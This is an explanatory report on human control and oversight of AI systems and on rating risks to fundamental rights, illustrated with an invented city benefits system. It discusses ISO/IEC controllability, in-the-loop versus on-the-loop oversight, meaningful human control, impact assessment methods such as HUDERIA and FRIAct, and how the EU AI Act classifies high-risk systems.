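# Human control of AI systems in proportion to the risk to rights

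## What it means for people to control an AI system

People control an AI system when they can see what it is doing and can change or stop it. For example, a city might use an AI system to review the files of 10,000 benefit recipients each month and recommend whether to continue or freeze each person's payment. The city could own this system without controlling it if nobody on its staff could read the software or halt it.

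### Controllability

In engineering, controlling a system means watching its output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. This definition appears in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

Suppose the city's system recommends about 500 freezes in an ordinary month and 1,500 in March. The benefits office expected about 500, so it holds the list while it finds out why the number is higher. If the office had never written down what it expected, it would have nothing to compare with the 1,500. The check also covers only what the office chose to compare. If the office compares only totals, it will miss a list of 500 freezes that names the wrong 500 people.

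Controllability is the property of a system that makes this kind of correction possible, and ISO/IEC set two conditions for it. The system must be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If it gives the city a bare list of names, with no score and no record of the data behind it, the office can give instructions but has to guess which one is right. If only the supplier can change the system's settings, the office can't correct a problem even when the dashboard shows it clearly.

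The first condition does not require a full explanation. In this vocabulary, a state is reflected in internal parameters or observable characteristics, and ISO/IEC think controllability can be important for techniques that cannot be fully explained. The city may never learn why a model gave one recipient a high score, but it can still see how many freezes fall in each district and act on that. ISO/IEC also advise designers to choose states that are meaningful for the organisation's work, last long enough to test, and can be observed and brought about by qualified people. For the city, "recommending, with all freezes on hold" would be a more useful state than "model running", from which the office would learn very little.

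ISO/IEC define the controller of an AI system as an authorised human or another external agent. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it. A script that holds the list whenever the number of freezes doubles would qualify as a controller, even when no staff are present. ISO/IEC therefore call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Controllability gives people a way to intervene, but the city still has to assign people to do so.

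The specification defines a control point as a part of the system's interface where a controller can act. The city's control points might include the score above which the system recommends a freeze, the button that holds the monthly list, and the box in which a caseworker overturns a single recommendation. Most caseworkers would have access only to the box. The specification also defines transfer of control as a change of controller, in which one agent releases a set of control points and another takes them over. When the caseworker who noticed the 1,500 freezes passes the matter to the head of benefits, control transfers even though nobody has corrected anything yet. The caseworker may then believe that the head has held the list while the head believes that the caseworker did so on Monday, in which case the list goes out.

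The burden of control includes both the resources an intervention uses and its effects on the outside world. Holding the March list takes the office some days of staff time. If the same list also releases the payments that should continue, the hold leaves 8,500 people waiting for their money, and most of the burden falls on recipients the system had not flagged.

For the same reason, switching a system off does not always make it safe. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Switching off the city's system is at least close to safe if payments continue by default, but it is unsafe for 10,000 people if no payment can go out without a recommendation. ISO/IEC also counts uncertain states as unsafe, so a month in which the city cannot tell whether the system read this year's income records or last year's is unsafe even before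 anyone finds an error. The worst is the out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. If the head of benefits presses "hold" while the link to the payment office is down, the freezes take effect on schedule, even if the model itself is working correctly.

### Control and oversight

People often use "control" and "oversight" as synonyms, both in regulation and in ordinary speech. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines control as acting directly on a system's operation, before or during it, such as through a programmed limit or a person halting it. Oversight takes place after the fact or is part of management and governance, and includes audits, appeals and liability rules. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to find them, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid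 the next one.

The distinction between control and oversight matters because they require different things. Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. The city could cap freezes at 600 a month in software, but it could not list beforehand every circumstance in which a freeze would be unjust. Oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and an appeals panel sees only the people who appeal. Oversight can also prevent harm only through control. If an auditor discovers that the system misreads shift workers' wages, the discovery prevents no harm until someone changes a setting or holds a list.

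Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as part of a single system that includes the line. They leave that choice to management, provided it states how the supervision works and what it is for. If the city treats its caseworkers as part of the system, their mistakes count as the system's, and someone else has to watch for mistakes by both the caseworkers and the AI.

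European law uses the terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises human oversight under the EU's AI Act as including the ability to monitor for anomalies and to intervene in, override or disregard what a system produces. Manheim and Homewood would call much of this control. In the broader usage, which is now common, human oversight means that people watch over a system in use and have the understanding, authority and means to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models it as a feedback loop of monitoring, deciding and intervening, which is close to the engineering definition of control, with a person as the controller. In this layered model, a radiologist who overrides a wrong output from a diagnostic system intervenes in real time. When she notices that the same error keeps returning and reports it, she passes the problem to people who can change the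 system, such as its developers.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also cites US nuclear policy, which forbids executive agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The phrase covers such different roles that it gives a system's designers little guidance.

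In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role rather than their position. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, which they compare to a gate. A human is on the loop when the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it, an ability they compare to a switch.

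Two versions of the city's procedure show the difference. In one, a freeze takes effect only when a caseworker confirms it. In the other, it takes effect on Friday unless a caseworker objects. If the caseworker is ill for a week, nobody loses a payment that week under the first procedure, but about 500 people do under the second. This supports Baum and Laux's view that such arrangements differ in kind, although a widely used scale of automation places them only one step apart, at levels 5 and 6.

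The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add a further approach, human in command, in which people decide whether, when and for what purpose to use a system. A city council exercises this kind of control when it limits the system to new claims or votes to abandon it, even if it never looks at a recommendation.

People on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux treat the timing as important. A caseworker who reviews the list before Friday can still prevent an individual payment from being frozen. An auditor who examines March's freezes in April can only change what the system does from then on. An official can also set a rule in advance, such as barring the system from recommending a freeze for anyone in hospital, and then revise it based on the results. Advance limits are sometimes the only option, as with a car's emergency braking, where nobody can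 step in during the braking but a person can adjust the distance at which it begins.

Baum and Laux conclude from these definitions that a person who must click "approve" may oversee less than a person who only watches. The approver is in the loop by definition, since nothing happens without her click. But if she clicks through 500 freezes in an afternoon, at under half a minute each, she has become another component of the process. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A trained colleague who studies the pattern of freezes and can halt the list fits that definition, even if she never opens a file. Manheim and Homewood have a similar worry about people whose job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made.

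Baum and Laux apply the point to two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a person at some point in the process. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Good oversight by a person on the loop may therefore protect people better than the perfunctory approval that the wording of Article 22 seems to allow.

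The argument is conceptual and compares a good watcher with a bad approver. A good approver, who reads each file and refuses some of them, is surely overseeing something. Baum and Laux would reply that she is both actor and overseer, and that these roles conflict because it is hard to stay critical of a process one is helping to run. Their reply is fair, though it rests partly on how they define oversight. They also accept that sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person already in the loop, in which case they would add an independent reviewer at a higher level. Watching is also hard, because a watcher must stay alert to a process she takes no part in. The approval gate has one advantage however good or bad the approver is, because no freeze takes effect if nobody turns up. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors real reviewers catch in either position.

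A reviewer's independence matters as well as her position. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case, with a surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue through an AI overlay and could not form the same judgement without it. A caseworker who opens the recipient's own file is like the judge. If she sees only the score and the few facts the software displays, she is closer to the surgeon, and her agreement is weak evidence that the system is right.

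### Meaningful human control

A person can be in a position to oversee an AI system without meaningfully controlling it. The term "meaningful human control" emerged from the debate on autonomous weapons to address this problem. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the non-governmental organisation Article 36 and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Its purpose is clearer, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, which are situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

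The best-known philosophical account is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that someone can be present and play a causal role yet hardly be in control, as when a person presses a button by reflex because a light comes on. They then borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions on machines, called tracking and tracing.

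Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in circumstances that did not actually arise as well as in those that did. For the city this yields a pair of conditionals:

- If a recipient were no longer entitled to the benefit, the system would recommend a freeze.
- If she were entitled to it, the system would not.

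Both have to hold across a wide range of possible cases, and people must decide how much reliability the purpose requires. Good results on past data do not establish that both will hold in other cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures showed snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A benefits system could make the same mistake with changes of address. If most past fraud cases happened to involve a recent move, the system would perform well on old files but then recommend freezing benefits for families displaced by a flood.

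The tracing condition requires that at least one human involved in the design or use of the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how different people can each meet only one of these requirements. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then meets the condition, even though no one intends any misuse. The supplier's engineer and the city's head of benefits could easily end up in the same position. Better training would help, as would a design that lets users find out beforehand whether the system will allow them to do what they ought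 to do.

Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. The reasons the system tracks may be those of legislators, and the person who understands it may be a designer. This makes the account more permissive than a requirement that a person approve the system's decisions. It is also stricter, because a caseworker's approval is not enough to satisfy it.

Another consequence of this account, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, is that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and the outcome traces back to her. A council would likewise be in control if it had the system pick out the recipients least likely to appeal.

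*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a stricter reading, on which a system is under meaningful control only if it responds to normative reasons, those that really bear on what ought to happen, and not just to whatever moves the person in charge. This is probably not an improvement for cases like the council's. The concept exists to keep somebody responsible, and saying that the council lacked meaningful control of a system that did exactly what it wanted would make the council harder to blame. The more permissive reading keeps the blame on the council, but it also means that control by itself does not protect the recipients.

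### Lawful treatment as part of the expected output

The protection has to come from what people expect of the system. ISO/IEC classify a system's states as safe or unsafe and, separately, as operating or failing to operate as specified. A system can therefore follow its specification and still be in an unsafe state. Suppose the city's rule is to recommend freezing a recipient's payments whenever their declared income differs from tax records by more than a tenth, and that freezes take effect automatically. The software applies the rule without error, but people with irregular wages trigger it month after month and lose their rent money without notice or a chance to explain. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the city may also be discriminating unlawfully. An engineer who compares the actual output with the specified output will find nothing to correct.

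The engineering definition can protect people's rights only if "expected output" includes lawful treatment, in terms that somebody can check. The city might require notice and reasons before any freeze takes effect, and require that wrongful freezes not fall more heavily on one group than on others. Public bodies have more such requirements to include than private firms do. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that many rules of human rights and administrative law aim to protect people against a powerful state, and that the state's extra responsibilities also apply when it uses AI. Its proposals for the public sector include designing systems to be transparent where possible and adopting a sunset clause, under which permission to use a system lapses unless somebody renews it.

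Software can check some of these requirements, for example by counting freezes by district, but a person has to judge whether a recipient had a fair chance to explain herself. The requirements also differ greatly in importance. A notice that arrives two days late and a family's loss of its home may both be unlawful, but no city can watch for both with equal effort. The effort each deserves depends on how severe the violation would be and how likely it is.

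## Rating how severe and how likely a rights violation is

Most methods for rating risks to people's rights take their idea of severity from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company judges a harm's severity by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return those people to their previous position. The UN human rights office's guide to the principles adds that a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone.

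A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreversible if it delayed. In ordinary business risk management, by contrast, a firm may rank a grave harm low because it rarely happens. Under the official commentary, severity is also relative to the other harms the company has found. The principles therefore set the order in which a company should address harms, but they do not set a score below which it can leave a harm unaddressed.

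The principles address companies, while public bodies, such as a city that pays benefits, have stricter duties. The methods for AI systems apply the same ideas to both.

### The benefits system in numbers

Suppose the city tests its system on past files before using it. In an ordinary month, the system recommends freezing payments to 500 of 10,000 recipients. Of those 500, 400 are no longer entitled to the money and 100 still are, so 1% of all recipients would wrongly lose a payment each month if every recommendation took effect.

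Most of these people would complain and get their money back within three weeks. But in about one wrongful freeze out of 100, the household would fall behind on its rent and lose its home. The city's largest ethnic minority makes up 2,000 of the 10,000 recipients and would receive 22 of the 100 wrongful freezes, close to its 20 percent share of recipients.

These figures don't account for any review by caseworkers, because the city needs the rating to decide how much review there should be. They concern two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: the right to social security and social assistance (Article 34) and the right not to suffer discrimination (Article 21).

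The monthly figures also don't show whether the same people are affected repeatedly. The 1,200 wrongful freezes over a year could affect 1,200 people once each or the same 100 people every month. The first case would have a wider scope, but the second would do much more harm to each person. The second is a real possibility if the system keeps misreading the same irregular wages.

### The Council of Europe's method

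The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It combines a general methodology, which the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, with a set of questions and examples called COBRA (context-based risk analysis), which the committee approved in February 2026.

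The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires its parties to manage these risks. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the US signed on the first day. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Parties may use or adapt HUDERIA, but it does not implement the treaty, and following it does not replace their treaty duties.

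COBRA has four steps. In the first, a team writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, how much people intervene in its work and who it may affect. The team should include people with technical and non-technical backgrounds. The city's team might include an engineer, a caseworker and a lawyer who knows benefits law.

In the second step the team looks for risk factors, conditions that go along with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Some concern the area where the system works, such as a history of discrimination there. Others concern the system's design, such as whether the data are up to date and represent the people affected. The rest concern how the organisation will use the system, such as whether it trains its staff. One COBRA example closely resembles the city's case. It is a tool that social workers use to determine access to benefits, in a field where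 many of the people affected are already vulnerable.

COBRA also gives examples of how many people a system may reach:

| Reach | Example |
|---|---|
| Small | A chatbot that an organisation with 60 employees uses to support survivors of domestic violence |
| Moderate | An employment agency's filter for about 10,000 job applicants a year |
| Large | A health insurer's predictions about 1.2 million policyholders |
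| Very large | A digital identity platform that controls access to social protection for over 50 million people |

The city's system would have a moderate reach. Reach measures only the number of people affected, so a moderate reach does not imply a moderate risk.

In the third step, the team lists each harm the system might cause and estimates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability for each group of people affected. The city would list a late payment and a lost home separately, even though both follow from a wrongful freeze. To judge scale, the team considers who would suffer most, here recipients with no savings. Scope covers how long people are affected as well as how many, so the team would have to find out whether the same 100 people are harmed repeatedly. Reversibility also depends on the person, since a recipient with relatives nearby may recover from an eviction sooner than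 one without. To estimate probability, the team can use data, expert judgement and knowledge of the setting.

The last step is triage. If the harms are insignificant or unlikely, the team can end the assessment there. If using the system would be incompatible with human rights, the organisation drops it. If the harms are serious but the system might still be acceptable, the team goes on to a fuller assessment. To help with this decision, the Council of Europe lists "zero questions", including whether existing processes would solve the problem better. The city could ask, for example, whether two more caseworkers checking files at random would find as many overpayments.

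The fuller assessment may include consulting the people affected. This could change the city's rating considerably, because recipients know how many days they can last without a payment and the benefits office may not. The team then rates each harm again and draws up a plan, producing a table that lists each area of concern, the harm, the outcome of the assessment and the response. Avoiding a harm is preferred to compensating people for it.

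HUDERIA lets the team choose how to combine the four estimates, whether with numbers, a matrix or verbal rules. It suggests that any method should account for both grave harms to a few people and lighter harms to many. This choice of method lets very different organisations use HUDERIA, but it also means that two cities with the same system and figures could both follow it and reach different ratings.

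### Rating each right separately

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) specifies what form the result should take. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, prepared this note for the European Commission's research ethics team to advise researchers who apply for EU money and the experts who review their proposals. It is not official EU guidance, although he designed the method to fit the AI Act.

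*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which the assessor considers how likely a harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to repair. The assessor then gives each right its own rating of low, medium, high or very high, without turning the ratings into numbers or averaging them across rights.

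The city might fill in such an assessment like this:

| | Social security | Non-discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | Wrongful freezes every month | No clear sign of unequal treatment |
| How many people | About 100 a month | Two more than an even split would give |
| How bad | Loss of rent and food money, and sometimes of a home | Small difference between the groups |
| How hard to repair | Three weeks for the money, perhaps never for the home | Fairly easy, if the office notices it |
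| Rating | Very high | Low |

The low rating covers only the minority whose figures the office compared. Disabled recipients might fare much worse, and the city would have to check their figures separately.

Suppose the city council wants a single figure. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average of the two ratings is 2.5, halfway between medium and high. If the office also assesses data protection and the right to good administration and rates both low, the average falls to 1.75, which is below medium, even though one household a month still loses its home. Averaging therefore lets the office lower its apparent risk by adding rights that the system barely affects.

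Mantelero has a related concern about data protection impact assessments, which EU law already requires for much risky processing of personal data. These assessments should in principle consider other rights too, but, as Rijo reports from the note, assessors pay those rights little attention and justify their conclusions in data protection terms. In its assessment, the city might establish that it has a legal basis for reading tax records and stores them securely, without asking what happens to a family whose payment stops.

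Software for this kind of assessment is starting to appear. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority released a free program in October 2026 that rates four indicators of risk for each affected right. A program can make sure that users don't skip a right, but the ratings still depend on what users know about the people affected.

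### Turning the ratings into numbers

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FRIAct that does produce scores. Seven of the paper's ten authors work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and banks that use AI for credit scoring are among those that will have to carry out these assessments.

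FRIAct has two parts. The first is a questionnaire about the system, with sections such as transparency and human oversight. Each answer has a risk level from 1 to 10. The assessor averages the answers within each section and then averages the sections. Some answers stop the assessment, such as an answer that nobody can override the system's decisions.

The second part is a matrix with a row for each right in the EU Charter. Before the system goes into use, the assessor gives each right three scores from 1 to 10: the intensity of the worst plausible harm, the effort needed to remedy it, and its likelihood. The calculation is then:

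- Severity = (intensity + effort of remedy) ÷ 2
- Impact = severity × likelihood
- Final score = 0.3 × questionnaire result + 0.7 × impact, with both on a scale up to 100

A system passes on a given right if it scores below 50. Between 50 and 75 it needs mitigation or monitoring, and at 75 or above the organisation cannot develop it as planned. Once the system is in use, the assessor averages likelihood with a score based on the system's measured performance. Cosentini and colleagues say that the weights and thresholds are arbitrary starting points.

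They test the method on an invented bank where AI scores loan applicants and a staff member makes the final decision. For human dignity, they give a wrongful refusal the maximum intensity of 10. They put the effort of remedy at 2 and the likelihood at 1, so severity and impact are both 6. The questionnaire result is 31, so the final score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5, which passes easily.

Averaging turns a harm of maximum intensity into one of middling severity because the harm is easy to remedy. Even if the assessors had rated a wrongful refusal as almost certain, at 9 out of 10, the score would have been 47.1 and the system would still have passed. Averaging has a similar effect in the questionnaire. After deployment, Cosentini and colleagues add a section on ownership and control, which gets the worst possible score of 10, but the overall result rises only from 3.1 to 4.1.

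Cosentini and colleagues give all nine rights they assess a low likelihood of 1 and an effort of remedy of 2, and they explain both by the strong human oversight in the bank's procedure. Oversight also gets the best possible score in the questionnaire. The low likelihood therefore depends on staff catching the system's mistakes, which nobody in the example has tested. If the city rated its system this way, it would assume that its caseworkers catch wrongful freezes, get a low score, and might then conclude that it needs few caseworkers. It can avoid this by first rating the risk without any human review, and then rating it again with only as much benefit from review as it has evidence for.

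The choice of rights also affects the result, because a right left out of the matrix is not scored. Cosentini and colleagues note that women, foreigners and disabled people may face algorithmic bias in credit scoring. Their matrix for the bank includes the integration of disabled people, but it has no row for non-discrimination.

Multiplication causes a different problem. Suppose the city uses FRIAct for the two harms that can follow from a wrongful freeze, with a questionnaire result of 40:

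| | Late payment | Lost home |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 5 | 9 |
| Effort of remedy | 3 | 9 |
| Severity | 4 | 9 |
| Likelihood | 9 | 1 |
| Impact | 36 | 9 |
| Final score | 37.2 | 18.3 |

Both harms pass, and losing a home appears to be the smaller risk. But under the UN principles, the city would deal with lost homes first.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives the expected harm, provided that the numbers measure real quantities. Suppose the council thinks losing a home is 200 times as bad as waiting three weeks for a payment. If one wrongful freeze in 100 leads to a lost home, the expected harm from lost homes is about twice that from late payments. In the table it is only a quarter as large, because a scale from 1 to 10 cannot show that one harm is 200 times as bad as another. FRIAct's scores are labels such as "serious" and "catastrophic" with numbers attached, and there is little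 reason to think that a harm scored 9 is 2.25 times as bad as one scored 4.

FRIAct's definition of likelihood also leaves open whether the assessor should estimate the chance of harm to a given person or to anyone in the affected group. The chance that a given recipient will lose her home in a given month because of the system is one in 10,000, so a likelihood of 1 seems reasonable, and with that rating the system passes comfortably. But the city can expect about 12 households to lose their homes in a year. If the assessor estimates the chance that this will happen to anyone in the city, the likelihood is 10, the impact is 90 and the final score is 75, which means that the city cannot go ahead as planned.

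FRIAct does have the advantage over verbal ratings that anyone can redo the sums and find these problems. A city that writes "medium" may have made the same mistakes without leaving any trace of them. Verbal ratings also have to combine severity and likelihood, but while multiplication applies one rule to every case, the designers of a verbal method can treat each combination separately. They could decide, for example, that an irreversible loss of a home never rates below high, however unlikely it is.

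### Whether anyone can score a right

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that a right is a claim that others must respect. On this view, the city either respected a recipient's right or violated it, so it makes no sense to call a violation "medium". Scoring could also do harm by suggesting that an organisation may accept violations if they are small enough.

The usual reply is that interferences with rights differ in degree, and that courts take this into account. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, a public body may limit most rights if the law provides for it, the limit respects the essence of the right, and the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim. To judge proportionality, a court must consider how heavily the measure affects people. A three-day freeze after a warning and a three-month freeze without one both interfere with a recipient's rights, but a court could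 easily uphold the first and strike down the second. Mantelero (2024) accordingly treats any restriction of a right, or prejudice to it, as an impact in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, so an assessor can rate an impact before anyone has decided whether it amounts to a violation.

The reply is sound for deciding what to deal with first. The city has to choose between checking cases of late notices and cases of lost homes this month, and it can't reasonably refuse to judge which is worse. The UN principles also require this comparison.

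Scoring does not work for deciding what is acceptable. If the law requires notice before a freeze and the city sends none, the freeze is unlawful even if the harm is slight and the score is 12. FRIAct is open to this objection because a system "passes" when its score is low enough. The scores also suggest hard-to-defend comparisons between rights. In the bank example, human dignity and the freedom to conduct a business both score 13.5, but probably no one would say the two risks are equally serious.

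The city can deal with this in two separate steps. A lawyer asks whether each expected effect of the system would be lawful. The team then rates all the harms, lawful or not, to decide where to focus its effort. This approach fits well with the position of ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, which wants assessments to aim mainly at preventing violations and to take their benchmarks from human rights standards. ENNHRI also asks that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from those who do.

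### Absolute rights

Interference with some rights can never be justified. Under the EU Charter, these include the rights not to be enslaved, tortured, or subjected to inhuman or degrading treatment. A city can't defend degrading treatment by showing that it saved money or affected only one family.

The European Court of Human Rights treats the ban on degrading treatment as absolute, so no competing interest can justify a violation, but treatment must reach a minimum level of severity to count as degrading. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the Court found that Greece had crossed this threshold by leaving an asylum seeker to live on the street for months with no means of meeting his basic needs. A payment that arrives three weeks late would probably not reach the threshold, but repeated payment freezes that leave a family without food or shelter for months might.

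An assessment should therefore treat absolute rights as a limit on what the system may do. HUDERIA's triage step allows this, since an organisation can reject a system as incompatible with human rights without weighing its advantages and disadvantages. FRIAct rates the ban on torture in the same matrix as the right to property, with the same formula and thresholds. A violation with the highest possible severity and a likelihood of 1 scores at most 37, so the system passes unless one of the questionnaire's blocking answers stops it.

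Likelihood still has some role, because no benefits system, even one run on paper, can eliminate the chance of leaving someone destitute. The city needs to estimate that chance to know what safeguards to build, such as a minimum payment that continues during any freeze. It must not accept that chance in exchange for lower administrative costs.

### Who has to carry out an assessment

*Article 27* of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The duty applies to the city because it is a public body and the Act classifies systems that evaluate eligibility for public assistance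 benefits as high-risk.

The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a law firm's copy of the provision, the duty applies to the first use of a system, and a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case. The deployer must update the information when any of it changes, so the city's updates will depend on what it learns from monitoring. The deployer must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

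These obligations will not apply to systems like the city's until 2 December 2027, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Deployers may need the extra time. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many did not know how to assess these risks systematically.

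The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026, open for comments until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from FRA, and its questions follow the items in the list above. The office is also looking for deployers to test it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

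An easy form may encourage people to complete it without much thought. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. Article 27 allows this, because it requires the deployer to describe the specific risks of harm but prescribes no scale for rating them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but does not explain how to combine the two. The city could therefore report that "some recipients may experience delays", which is a real risk, and leave out the households that lose their homes.

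The assessment also lists risk and human oversight side by side, so the city could easily write that caseworkers review every freeze and then describe the remaining risk as small, as in the bank example. If the city rates the 100 wrongful freezes and the lost home before it describes the review, it will at least know what the caseworkers have to prevent.

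## Matching the strength of control to the risk

A risk rating affects a system only when a rule attaches a duty to it. Lawmakers usually do this by sorting systems into classes and requiring stronger control in the higher ones. The EU's AI Act sorts mainly by a system's purpose, a Canadian directive for federal departments by a department's score on a questionnaire, and a voluntary framework from Singapore by the probability and severity of harm.

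### The EU's classes

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in ways unrelated or disproportionate to it. Another is recognising emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. The Act requires much less for lower-risk systems. Companies must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, for example, but have no comparable duties for most other systems.

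A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product whose safety an outside body must check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city's system is therefore high-risk, and would be even if the city had rated every right "low", because lawmakers rated this use in advance for everybody. The system might move into the banned class if the city fed parking fines and neighbours' complaints into it.

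### What takes a system out of the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a system can still be high-risk when a caseworker makes the final decision, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The Commission treats human oversight as something high-risk systems need, so a provider cannot take a system out of the class simply by adding oversight.

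This avoids the circular reasoning in the bank example, where the assessors assumed good oversight and therefore found little risk. If the mere presence of a reviewer took a system out of the class, it would also remove the legal duty to make sure the reviewer can do the job.

Article 6(3) of the Act does let a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if the system does one of these things:

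- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of aspects of someone's life, such as their economic situation or reliability. The city's system evaluates recipients in this way, so its provider cannot use the exemption. The system also makes a specific recommendation in each case, which is more than preparatory work.

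Other software in a benefits office is closer to the border, as the Commission's examples show:

| Tool | Class in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Flags applications that may be fraudulent, for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Points a caseworker to the relevant legal provisions in general | Exempt |
| Gives a caseworker facts such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
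| Summarises medical reports for a caseworker | Exempt |
| Suggests which caseworker should handle an application | Not on the list at all |

The summarising tool is a doubtful case. A caseworker who reads a one-page summary of a 40-page medical report may miss a sentence that would have changed her decision. The Commission exempts the tool partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports herself, but the provider cannot easily know whether caseworkers do this.

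Providers might also try to escape the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts. The city's supplier could sell one module that collects tax records, another that compares them with declared income, and a third that sorts recipients by the size of the difference. If the modules' combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission would judge them as one system, and none of them could claim an exemption separately. The same applies to AI agents that work towards a high-risk purpose through linked actions. A procedural tool keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of individual cases.

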